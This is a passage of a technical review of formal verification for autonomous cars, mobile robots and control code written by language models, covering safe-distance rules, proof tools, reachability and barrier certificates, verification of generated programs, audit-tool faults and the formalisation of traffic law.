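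The proof must still rule out contact before the cars stop. At the moment of contact the follower must be at least as fast as the leader, since otherwise the gap would be growing. If the follower's guaranteed braking b is also smaller than the leader's braking B, the follower would stop level with the leader or beyond it, contrary to the invariant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and Strauss and Mitsch all assume that b is smaller than B, but this assumption is easy to overlook when copying the formula. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 9 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, while a lorry ahead of it travelling at 20 m/s and braking at only 3 m/s² needs 67. Without a response time, the formula therefore gives a required gap of zero. But if both brake at once, the car hits the lorry unless it starts at least 8.3 metres behind.

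Strauss and Mitsch proved the RSS rule in KeYmaera X with an invariant about stopping points. They also proved that d is the smallest safe distance, since the cars can collide if they start any closer. When two cars meet head-on in a single lane, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of two full stopping distances, which is 190.7 metres with the values above. Their proofs cover only motion along the lane. They leave sideways motion to future work because the same invariants don't carry over directly. A car can reverse its sideways drift without first stopping and changing gear.

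In traffic, the program can apply the rule to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the proof would have to cover all the vehicles together.

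### Proofs for whole streets and whole manoeuvres

The formula is older than RSS. Strauss and Mitsch point out that Loos, Platzer and Nistor used an equivalent one in their 2011 proof for adaptive cruise control. The proof shows that the cars never collide, however many there are, even when cars join from an on-ramp or another lane. But its model assumes that every car on the street runs the verified controller, and it covers only motion along straight lanes.

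RSS replaces the first of these assumptions with rules of responsibility. If another driver cuts in recklessly and causes a crash, the automated car has broken no rule and the theorem remains true. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the logic behind RSS, likewise excludes a comet striking the road from the proof, and nobody would hold the car responsible for that.

Avoiding collisions also doesn't ensure that a car gets where it has to go. Suppose a car in the first lane has a fault and must stop at a marked place on the shoulder, two lanes over, with other vehicles in between. If it obeys only the distance rule, it may still be in the first lane when it draws level with that place. It can speed up to merge ahead of another vehicle, but then it may be going too fast to stop in time.

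*Goal-aware RSS* adds reaching the goal to what the proof must show. It uses statements with four parts, which *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) writes as

[P] α [Q] : S.

If the precondition P holds when the manoeuvre α begins, then α finishes, the goal Q holds at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. The engineer splits the pull-over into stages, such as a change to lane 2 and a change to lane 3, and works backwards from the last one. Each stage must end in a state that satisfies the precondition of the next. This applies the weakest-precondition method from code verification to driving. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how these preconditions combine into one condition for the whole scenario.

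The original derivation offers less assurance than a KeYmaera X proof because it was only partly machine-checked. Mathematica did the algebra, but people applied the logical rules by hand. Each new type of scenario also needs its own derivation. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), for example, extends the method to intersections.

### What "safe" means for a robot among people

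A robot in a hallway has no lanes, and people may walk towards it from any side. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the dynamic window algorithm, a standard method in which a robot considers many curved paths and keeps only those on which it could still stop in time. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove several versions of safety, each with different assumptions about the obstacles and a different required distance from them.

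If nothing else moves, the robot may accelerate only when its distance to every obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aρ²/2 + ρv).

This expands to the RSS distance behind a stationary leader. If obstacles can move at up to V, the robot has to add the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot responds and brakes. The table applies the formulas to a robot that travels at 1 m/s, accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and responds within 0.1 s. People around it walk at up to 1.5 m/s, and for passive friendly safety they also react within 0.5 s and decelerate at 1.5 m/s² or more.

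| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | it never touches an obstacle | obstacles never move | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | it never touches an obstacle while it is moving | a top speed for obstacles | 1.38 m |
| Passive friendly safety | it also stops with enough room for others to stop | a top speed, reaction time and braking for obstacles | 2.88 m |
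| Passive orientation safety | passive safety for what it can see, and it stops within its field of view | a top speed, and that unseen obstacles keep clear of it | 1.38 m to visible obstacles |

A robot can satisfy passive safety and still stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no time to react. The resulting collision does not violate passive safety because the robot was standing still. Passive friendly safety rules this out but requires twice the distance. It is also harder to prove, because the proof must show that the obstacle has some way to stop, which is a claim of the form ⟨α⟩P about the obstacle's motion.

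These proofs also allow for imperfect sensors and brakes, provided the error has a known limit. If the measured position may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the robot keeps another 10 centimetres away. If the measured speed may be too low by 0.1 m/s, the robot calculates with the higher value, and the passive distance rises from 1.38 to 1.53 metres. If poor grip may reduce braking to half the commanded force, the distance grows to 2.51 metres. Mitsch and colleagues assume nothing about how likely each error is, only that it never exceeds the limit, so a limit that holds with 99% probability gives no certain guarantee. The models also assume that the robot overlooks no obstacle. It checks its choice against every obstacle or, in the last row of the table, against every one in its field of view.

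A cautious safety rule can make a robot inefficient. The basic rule encloses the robot's possible path in a square, even when the robot is driving in a tight circle. In one example, a robot travelling at 4 metres per second completes two circles in a second and never gets more than 0.64 metres from its starting point, yet the rule requires 4 metres of clearance. Mitsch and colleagues proved a refined rule that measures the distance from the obstacle to the robot's circular path.

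A robot that never moves satisfies every row of the table, so they also proved progress properties. For a robot that drives to a waypoint on a straight line, they showed that at least one run enters the goal region and that no run overshoots it. The region must be long enough for the robot to stop inside it, which means at least 0.35 metres for the robot in the table approaching at 1 m/s. The theorem shows that the safety rules allow the robot to reach the goal, but not that a particular controller will get it there, since a controller that waits forever also obeys the rules.

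### Following all the motions at once

With an invariant, the engineer doesn't need to calculate where the machine goes, but someone has to find the invariant. *Reachability analysis* instead calculates the set of states the machine could be in and checks whether any of them are forbidden.

If a car starts between 0 and 1 metre, at 29 to 31 m/s, and brakes at 6 to 8 m/s², then after one second it is between 25 and 29 metres, at 21 to 25 m/s. After two seconds it is between 42 and 51 metres, so the uncertainty in its position has grown from 1 metre to 9. A tool repeats this calculation in small time steps, and at each one it also encloses the positions in between, so that it doesn't miss a collision between steps. If the enclosing sets contain no forbidden state, the car is safe for the period calculated. To extend the result to all later times, the tool needs a further argument, for instance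 that a new set lies entirely inside an earlier one.

Manganaris and colleagues list two main families of such methods. Set propagation pushes simple shapes such as boxes through the equations, as in this example. It can handle many variables when the equations are linear. With curved motion, the shapes have to include some states the car can't reach, and this excess tends to grow at every step until the result is too coarse to use. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear motion well, but it usually calculates on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, position and speed along one line need 10,000 cells. Two cars on a plane, each with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, need 10¹⁶ cells, or ten petabytes at one byte per cell.

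An SMT solver can search through the motion without constructing these sets. Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, model a drone that moves in discrete steps through a bounded space while its battery runs down. The flight rules are fixed, but the altitude limits and the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones are unknowns. The solver looks for an arrangement and a flight that together break the mission's requirements. A solution is a complete failure scenario that an engineer can replay. If there is none, the mission is safe for every arrangement the model allows, but only up to the stated limits on steps and obstacles, and only if real flight matches the modeled steps closely enough.

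All this happens before the machine moves. Some vehicles also recalculate reachable sets while driving. These sets stay small because each calculation starts from a known situation and covers only a few seconds.

### Barrier functions, and language models that propose them

A *barrier function* B assigns a number to every state. B must be at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and increasing as the machine moves through any state where B equals zero. To reach an unsafe state, the machine would have to take B from zero to below zero, which it cannot do because B is increasing there. The inequality B ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant, and like any other invariant it holds for all time once proved.

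Finding a barrier is the hard part. A common method searches only polynomials and tries to write each required condition as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For a condition of degree 6, the tool has to find a 10 × 10 matrix with two variables and a 1,771 × 1,771 matrix with 20. The matrix grows more slowly than a grid would as variables are added, but the method can't find a suitable barrier that doesn't have the chosen form.

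Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model guess the function instead. For systems with a controller, it proposes the control program as well. One of their examples has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The equations include a cosine. The model proposed the barrier

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

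and a controller that pushes each variable towards zero with a force of −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²). The barrier is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the claim is that the system never leaves this circle.

The framework turned the proposal into four conditions: that the controller stays within its limits, that B has the right sign in the starting states, that it has the right sign in the unsafe ones, and that B increases everywhere on the circle. SMT solvers confirmed the first three. The last involves the cosine, and the only suitable solver stopped without an answer after 30 seconds. That condition was then proved in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. A language model wrote the proof and succeeded on the third attempt. One of the two failed attempts cited a lemma under a name that doesn't exist. On the circle, the controller's push makes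 B grow at a rate of at least 1, the interaction between the variables reduces this by at most 0.7, and the cosine term does not reduce it, so B always grows at a rate of at least 0.3.

The language model does not have to be trustworthy for this to work. If it proposes a false barrier, a solver finds a counterexample or the proof fails, and the model tries again. The theorem that Lean checks is fixed in advance, and the framework rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. The guarantee still depends on the solvers and the translation into their input language being correct.

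The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. With a single proposal and no feedback, the success rate was 17.1 percentage points lower, and solvers alone could not settle 22 of the 81 successful certificates. Cao and colleagues built the benchmark partly because older collections consist mostly of small polynomial systems that suit existing solvers. Only seven of 29 published entries with five or more variables remained after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, so they added larger systems of their own. The results show that the search for certificates is becoming easier to automate, at least for systems whose equations are already written down.

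### From the model to running code

The hybrid program at the start of this section cannot run on a car, because it leaves the acceleration open. An engineer has to choose one, for example with this short program:

```
d = 0.5*v + 0.25 + (v + 1)**2/12 - u**2/16
if gap >= d:
    a = 2
else:
    a = -6 if v > 0 else 0
```

The program above is the braking rule from the first section with a threshold that depends on both speeds. To extend the safety theorem to this program, the engineer proves *refinement*, meaning that the program makes only choices the hybrid program permits. The ride would be unpleasant because the program either accelerates or brakes as hard as the rule requires. A smoother controller would need only a new refinement proof, since the proof about motion does not change.

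Strauss and Mitsch proved one such refinement and defined a translation from a restricted form of hybrid programs into Python. They proved that the Python code can reach only states that the original program could reach. This theorem treats Python's floating-point numbers as real numbers. If rounding makes d slightly too small, the program may accelerate when the exact formula would require braking. The theorem then no longer applies, although the physical effect is negligible.

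VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, closes this gap and several others. It starts from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X and generates a program that checks each control decision and switches to a safe fallback if a check fails. In place of each real number, the program computes an interval that always contains the exact value. It accepts a decision only if the whole interval passes the check, so rounding can cause unnecessary braking but cannot make it accept a decision that fails the exact check. A compiler that has itself been proved correct then translates the program into machine code. The team used three theorem provers, including KeYmaera X, whose reasoning they rechecked in one of the other two. They also ran the compiled program on a real robot.

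No theorem proves that the robot moves as the equations predict. VeriPhy's program uses a method called ModelPlex to compare the robot's motion with those predictions during operation, but it can detect a mismatch only after it happens. The guarantee also assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the theorem provers, the transfer of results between them, and the processor all work correctly.

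Most projects prove fewer of these links. For the dynamic window algorithm, another team had already verified a C program in the proof assistant Isabelle, but argued about the robot's motion only on paper. Mitsch and colleagues proved the motion part and present the two results as complementary. In their model, the controller sets accelerations, while the original algorithm sets speeds directly, as if a robot could change speed instantly, so someone still has to argue that the verified code and the verified model describe the same robot.

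A more realistic model would match the physical machine more closely, but it would also make the proof harder. Strauss and Mitsch expect that if the model included tyre friction, for example, the equations would no longer have a simple solution, and the prover would need more advanced methods than it did for constant acceleration. They suggest using simulation and testing to judge whether the simpler model is good enough.

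## Can control code written by language models be verified?

A prover checks a language model's program the same way it checks an engineer's, so the methods described above still apply. Repair may be quicker, because a language model can rewrite a program in seconds when a tool returns a counterexample. The specification is the harder problem. In the truck projects, engineers worked from existing written requirements. A language model can write the program, the property and the translation of both into logic, and a successful proof may then show only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

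### A right turn, from instruction to counterexample

In most of these systems, a person gives an instruction and a language model writes a program for it. Software then translates the program into a form that a tool can check. The tool either proves that the program has the required property or returns a counterexample, in which case the language model tries again.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, applied these steps to driving in 2024. They asked Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, how to turn right at a traffic light. In shortened form, it answered:

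```
1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If it is green, drive forward.
3. Look for a car from the left.
4. If there is none, look for a pedestrian on the right.
5. If there is none, turn right.
```

The model then rephrased its steps using a fixed vocabulary of observations, such as "car from left", and four actions. An algorithm turned the result into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted moves between them. People supplied everything else: a second automaton showing which situations at the junction can follow one another, and 15 traffic rules written in temporal logic. One rule forbids a right turn while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

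The model checker NuSMV explored every combined run of the two automata and found one that breaks this rule. The program checks for cars in step 3, then waits in step 4 while a pedestrian crosses. During the wait, the light turns red and a car approaches from the left. The program doesn't check left again, so it turns into the car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a person would probably have missed this fault. A person may well have found it in a list of only five steps, but the checker found it without anyone having to suspect step 4.

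They used such results to train the language model. For each task they sampled several answers, ranked them by the number of rules they satisfied, and fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90%, or from 9 of the 15 rules to between 13 and 14. This is not the share of programs that pass verification, because a program that satisfies 14 rules still fails, and the rule it breaks may be the one about pedestrians. The fine-tuned model writes better drafts, but someone still has to check each one.

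Its new program for the right turn satisfied all 15 rules. It checks for cars and pedestrians in the same step and turns if there are none, which closes the gap in the old version. It also checks the traffic light, but the colour does not affect what it does next. American law generally allows a right turn on red only after a full stop, and the new program does not include one. Either none of the rules covers this case or the model of the junction contains no situation in which it matters.

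The rule for pedestrians, □(pedestrian → ◇ stop), is also loose. It requires only that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. A car that drives straight over the crossing and stops at the next junction satisfies it.

The proof also assumes that every action succeeds and every observation is correct. Yang and colleagues claim that the controllers transfer to real cars with "the same degree of formal guarantee" because an object detector was about as accurate on real photographs as on simulated images. But this means only that the detector misses objects about equally often in both settings, while the proof requires that it never miss one.

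### Checking the program that the robot runs

The driving study checked a list of sentences that an algorithm had converted into an automaton. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) checks the executable program instead. The system's designer supplies functions that answer yes-or-no questions about the surroundings and functions that carry out actions. The language model combines these into a program, and a parser converts the program into an automaton using a fixed rule for each keyword. The parser can't handle constructs for which it has no rule.

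The designer writes the safety specification, but nobody has to describe how the environment behaves. The model checker represents each situation as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions about the environment, and it allows any situation to follow any other. Ten questions give 1,024 possible situations. A proof therefore needs no assumptions about how traffic lights or people behave, but the checker may report counterexamples that could never happen, such as a door that opens and closes at every step. Fine-tuning the language model on programs that had passed verification raised the probability that it would write a program meeting the specification by 30 percent.

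A theorem in the same paper is meant to save work on long tasks. If several programs each satisfy a safety specification, a robot may run them one after another without a new check, provided that the switch between programs causes no violation. However, the condition, as printed, covers nothing after the first moment of the second program. This is enough for a rule about a single moment, such as the one for right turns, but not for a rule that depends on what happened earlier.

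Suppose a robot that has picked up a knife must never approach a person afterwards. One program picks up the knife and ends. Another drives to the door and then approaches a person. Each program obeys the rule when it runs alone, and driving to the door after picking up the knife doesn't break the rule, so the condition holds. But if the robot runs the first program and then the second, it carries the knife to the person. The checker would have to verify the second program for every history the first can produce to rule this out.

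### When the language model also writes the property

In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes the specification as well as the code. The system, NeSyRo, controls a robot arm with Python code written by GPT-4o-mini. The model first turns the instruction and the observations so far into a task specification, which lists goals and constraints, and then writes code to match. The SMT solver Z3 checks the code against the specification and reports any constraint that the code violates.

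If the model misreads the instruction, the same mistake can enter both the code and the specification, and Z3 will not detect it. The repair loop adds another weakness. In the published pseudocode, each new attempt produces a new specification along with the new code, so an attempt can pass because its specification is weaker than the previous one. However, people write the description of each skill, including when the arm may use it and what it changes, and this limits the mistakes the model can make.

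After the solver check, NeSyRo estimates whether each step will work in the arm's current surroundings. A planner checks the step's preconditions against the arm's observations, and a second language model scores how plausible the step is. If the combined score is too low, the system writes a short program to gather the missing information, for example by testing whether a drawer is locked.

On a real robot arm that lacked some of the information it needed, NeSyRo completed 57.5% of tasks, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies, an earlier method that runs the generated code without these checks. The number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7.

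The solver seems to account for only a small part of NeSyRo's improvement over Code as Policies. In simulation, Ahn and colleagues also tested Code as Policies with an added SMT check. The check raised the average success rate across their 16 combinations of task type and available information from 35.6% to 38.8%, while the full NeSyRo system reached 68.8%. Most of the improvement probably comes from looking before acting. Another method, in which a language model reviewed the code, produced more compile errors than the unchecked code when information was missing. Ahn and colleagues attribute these errors to hallucinated reviews.

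Nearly a third of the real tasks failed even when the arm had all the relevant information. Tasks in a dark room succeeded only 20% of the time, mainly because the arm could not press the light switch accurately enough. A check of the code's logic can't find this fault, because the logic is based on the assumption that pressing the switch turns on the light.

### A small language with built-in conditions

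Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, restrict what the language model can write. Their system, VeBot, gives it a small command language for a household robot with wheels and an arm. A program might look like this:

```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
list = get_objects;
if "remote" in list:
    grasp "remote";
    goto 3, 2, 0;
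```

The first command, `slam`, starts the software that builds a map and locates the robot on it. A compiler checks spelling, grammar and the order and type of commands. It rejects `backward -0.5`, because distances must be positive, and any `goto` that comes before `slam`. The language model receives the line number and cause of each error and corrects the program.

While the robot works, a second checker compares each command with the current map before the robot carries it out. It rejects `forward 3` if there are only two metres of free space, and `grasp` if the object is out of reach. When a command leads into unmapped space, the robot first drives to a nearby point, updates its map and resumes the check. According to Nie and colleagues, VeBot outperforms earlier methods across several language models, including some small enough to run on a local computer.

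These checks catch real mistakes, but what they guarantee is limited. The designers wrote a condition for each command but none for the task, so a program that fetches the wrong bottle passes. The robot also starts work before the whole program has been checked. In one of the paper's examples, it has already driven to the remote control when the check shows that it cannot reach the delivery point. This hardly matters with a remote control, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil might have nowhere to put it down. A check against the current map also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid a person who steps into its path a moment later.

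| System | Tasks | Who writes the property | Tool | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, driving | manoeuvres such as turns at junctions | people, as 15 traffic rules | model checker | no run in the model of the junction breaks the rules |
| Yang and colleagues, robot programs | robot tasks built from supplied functions | the system's designer | model checker | no sequence of observations leads to a violation |
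| Ahn and colleagues | moving objects and opening drawers with information missing | the language model | SMT solver | the code agrees with the model's own specification |
| Nie and colleagues | household jobs such as fetching objects | the designers of the command language | compiler and runtime checker | the program is well formed, and the next command is possible on the current map |

### Truck code from contracts

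Vehicle makers that already write contracts for their functions can use them to prompt a language model. The 2024 study *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* tried this on three cases from Scania. Language models wrote C code from formal contracts, plain-language descriptions or both, and some of it was formally correct without any repair loop. Because engineers write the contracts, a proof gives the same guarantee as it would for handwritten code.

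Like the handwritten modules that Amilon's team verified, generated code can pass its proof and still break coding guidelines or call functions that it shouldn't. Using a language model to write only the code may also save less labour than it seems to, because the contracts for the handwritten modules were much longer than the code.

### Cheaper proofs, so far for software

Language models have also begun to write proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. The borrow checker prevents conflicting uses of the same data. The work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but a person still had to devise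 new proof strategies. The estimate suggests that AI saved roughly three-quarters of the time, though nobody repeated the work without it to check.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point that receives the inputs. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned the tests for 239 entry points into mathematical specifications and then wrote the proofs, which were checked by Rocq, another proof assistant.

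The property is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not try them all. One bug Claude found, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why fuzzing missed it.

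The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone will read. Nobody needs to read them as long as Rocq is sound and people can judge the specifications. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they depend on an accurate model of the processor and operating system rather than on a correct compiler.

Anthropic says the verified software is not free of errors. Each guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The proofs apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all their library code in one file and run in a modelled Linux environment.

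These are software libraries for tasks such as decompressing files, decoding images and parsing XML. None of them controls a physical machine, and the proofs don't model motion or perception. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy the no-crash property, unless one of the test's assertions compared its output with the original. Similarly, a proof that the braking rule's code never crashes would not show whether the car avoids collisions. A car also contains plenty of ordinary software that decodes images and messages, and this method could be useful there.

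Specifying that a library must not crash takes little knowledge of what the library is for, and the fuzz tests already existed. Specifying correct behaviour takes more work. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a project in which engineers and AI agents drafted specifications for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The agents then wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program matches the specified behaviour, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything. Careful driving, unlike encryption, has no mathematical definition to start from.

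### A proof, an agreement and a test

Language models are much better at reasoning about a property when they are told what it is. Anthropic tested this with 21 known logic bugs, in which a program violates a rule that its code only implies. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 8 of them by writing informal correctness proofs from the source code alone. It found the other 13 as well when researchers also supplied the rule. When the model reviewed the code instead of writing proofs, supplying the rule raised the number found from 11 to 20. Recent models remembered many of the older bugs from their training data, but this can hardly explain the difference, since the same model was tested with and without the rule. A language model that writes the specification for its own control program has to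 supply such rules itself.

A right-turn program might check for pedestrians but not for cars. If a person has written the rule about cars, as in the driving study, the model checker returns a run in which a car comes from the left. If the language model writes the specification and omits cars there too, the solver finds no violation. Its proof is correct, but the property it proves does not cover the danger from cars.

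A simulator could expose the fault, but only in a run where a car arrives at the wrong moment. If that happens in 1% of turns, there is a 37% chance that a hundred simulated turns will miss it. Even so, Yang and colleagues call simulation "a substitute for formal verification" when no model of the environment is available. They ran their controllers in the driving simulator Carla and calculated the percentage of runs that obeyed each of five of the 15 rules. All five percentages rose after fine-tuning, as had the model-checking score. This agreement supports using the simulator to rank programs for training, but it doesn't prove that a program will always obey the rules.

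## What does a proof miss when its specification or assumptions are wrong?

A right-turn program that never checks for cars can pass verification if its specification has no property about cars. People can also write the right property incorrectly, or make a false assumption about the world, such as how hard a car can brake. Occasionally the proof tool itself has a fault and reports a proof that does not exist. In all of these cases a program that misbehaves is reported as proved, but people have to look for the mistake in different places.

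The hardest specification error to rule out is a missing property. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. A user has some set *U* of acceptable programs in mind. If the specification faithfully captures what the user wrote, every program in *U* satisfies it, but so do many others, because people leave things unsaid. In their IT automation example, the instruction to create a file at a certain path doesn't mention the file's contents or owner. A verifier can show that a program satisfies the specification, but not that it belongs to *U*, because only the user knows what *U* contains.

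### A controller that never finished

The best-documented example comes from a simulated steel mill, so it concerns industrial control rather than driving. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for hot rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The team audited 174 of the controllers and published an unusually full account, including the faults in their own audit tool.

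Three of the audit's 11 specifications concern safety. They require that the controller never take the slab below its target thickness, never remove more in one pass than the mill allows, and never request a negative reduction. The SMT solver Z3 proved all three for all 174 controllers.

The programs got a perfect result despite their uneven quality because the simulator limits what they can choose. Before each pass, it gives the controller a list of permitted reductions. The largest is the smallest of three values: the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness and the thickness still to be removed. The proof shows that every reduction on this list has the three properties. The audit uses 207 inputs to test only whether a controller chooses from the list, which the simulator enforces anyway. The proofs are therefore mainly evidence about the list, and would also hold for a controller that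 chose from it at random.

The best controller scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller written by hand. Siboni and colleagues then tried both on 42 unfamiliar cases, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The best controller stalled on 5 of them, while the handwritten one completed 40. In simplified form, the best controller chooses the reduction like this:

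```
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= largest_permitted:
    reduction = remaining                        # finish in one pass
else:
    reduction = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))   # keep rolling
```

In one of the failed cases, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The permitted reductions go up in steps of 0.1 mm, and the largest was 3.4 mm. Because the remaining amount exceeded 3.4 mm by 15 nanometres, the controller took the second branch and requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the controller made the same request until the run ended.

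None of the 11 specifications rules this out, because none requires progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line property that would have caught the stall:

if at least 1 mm remains and the list permits a 1 mm pass, the reduction is at least 1 mm.

The proofs did not cover this slab, because they assume a target between 5 and 15 mm, but the same fault occurs within that range. With a 5 mm target, the controller removes 2.0 mm from a slab 7.00 mm thick but requests only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick. Checking the extra line would have exposed the problem even if nobody had thought to try a 2 mm target.

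Even with that line, the proof would not guarantee that the controller finishes the job. Removing 98 mm from a slab at 1 mm per pass takes 98 passes, but the simulator allows only 25. A controller could also obey the line and still leave half a millimetre that no later pass could remove.

The specifications also omit the limits on the mill's force and torque. The best controller exceeded those limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 for the handwritten one. A mill's owner might well consider this the more serious gap, since overloading can damage the equipment.

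### When the proof tool is wrong

Another of the 11 specifications requires that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, all else being equal. The best controller violates this for slabs of 7.00 and 7.05 mm. Yet an earlier version of the audit tool reported a proof of this property for 63 controllers, including the best one.

Z3 cannot read Python, so a translator first turns each controller into constraints. For this property it translates the program twice, with a thicker slab in one copy and all other inputs the same, and Z3 looks for a case in which the thicker slab gets the smaller reduction. The trouble arose with code of this kind:

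```
reduction = 0
reduction = choose_from(permitted)   # the translator cannot follow this
```

The translator kept the 0 from the first line when it should have marked the reduction as unknown after the second. Z3 then compared 0 with 0 and correctly found no violation, but it had checked a different program from the one that would run. The same defect produced equally worthless refutations for 45 other controllers. The corrected tool no longer gives an answer for any of the 174 and leaves this property to random tests, which found violations in 13 controllers but missed the one in the best controller.

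The tool also checked the waiting-time property incorrectly. This property requires a slab with smaller grains to wait at least as long between passes as one with larger grains. The tool compared a fixed formula with itself, so it proved the property for every controller. After the correction, it proved the property for 98 of them. Other defects produced false failures. The test generator's lists of permitted actions differed slightly from the simulator's, so 22 controllers appeared to break rules they had obeyed.

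People usually investigate a false alarm, because it stops a program they want to use, but a false proof gives them no reason to look. Siboni and colleagues found theirs by running the tool on the whole collection of controllers, and they conclude that verification tools for generated code need tests of their own. An obvious test is to run the tool on programs with known faults. The defects they describe were all in code written for this one audit, not in Z3, which many other projects use and check. A project that verifies a control program will often need some code written specially for it too.

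### From traffic law to formula

Traffic law already gives drivers a written specification. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff proposed using it to settle liability. They argue that a vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if it is proven to always obey the rules. But legislators wrote the rules for human drivers and courts. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call them "fuzzy and not well defined", and had to interpret the law before they could express rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic.

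In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated traffic rules for German motorways into logical formulas. They collected the requirements from the statute, an international convention and court decisions, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Then they defined each term mathematically and wrote the formula.

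Take the rule on following distance. German law requires a gap large enough for the driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead if it brakes unexpectedly. The restated version adds that when another vehicle cuts in and takes away the gap, the car has a fixed time to restore it. In simplified notation, the formula is

□(same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬cut_in_began_in_last_3_s → gap > d),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and

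d = vρ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

This is the RSS distance, in the same symbols as before, without the acceleration during the response time.

The team had to make several choices that the law leaves open. They had to define when a cut-in begins, and they allowed 3 seconds after it, during which this formula lets the car get even closer. They set the response time to 0.3 seconds and the braking rates to 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, these values give a required gap of 11.1 metres, which the car covers in less than 0.4 seconds. The RSS example in an earlier section required 39.1 metres at the same speed, mostly because it assumed weaker brakes, so a proof that a car always keeps "the safe distance" could refer to either gap.

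Many human drivers did not keep even the shorter distance. Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles and found that only 63% obeyed this rule throughout, and 37% obeyed all eight rules they evaluated.

Lawyers could judge whether such choices are reasonable, but few projects have asked them. In a later paper on intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff note that only two of the earlier formalisations of traffic law they list took court decisions and lawyers' feedback into account. They add that the RSS rules have no legal basis. Language models can now do some of the formalisation too, with the same risk that a misreading of the law ends up in the property to be proved. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites one such system, TR2MTL.

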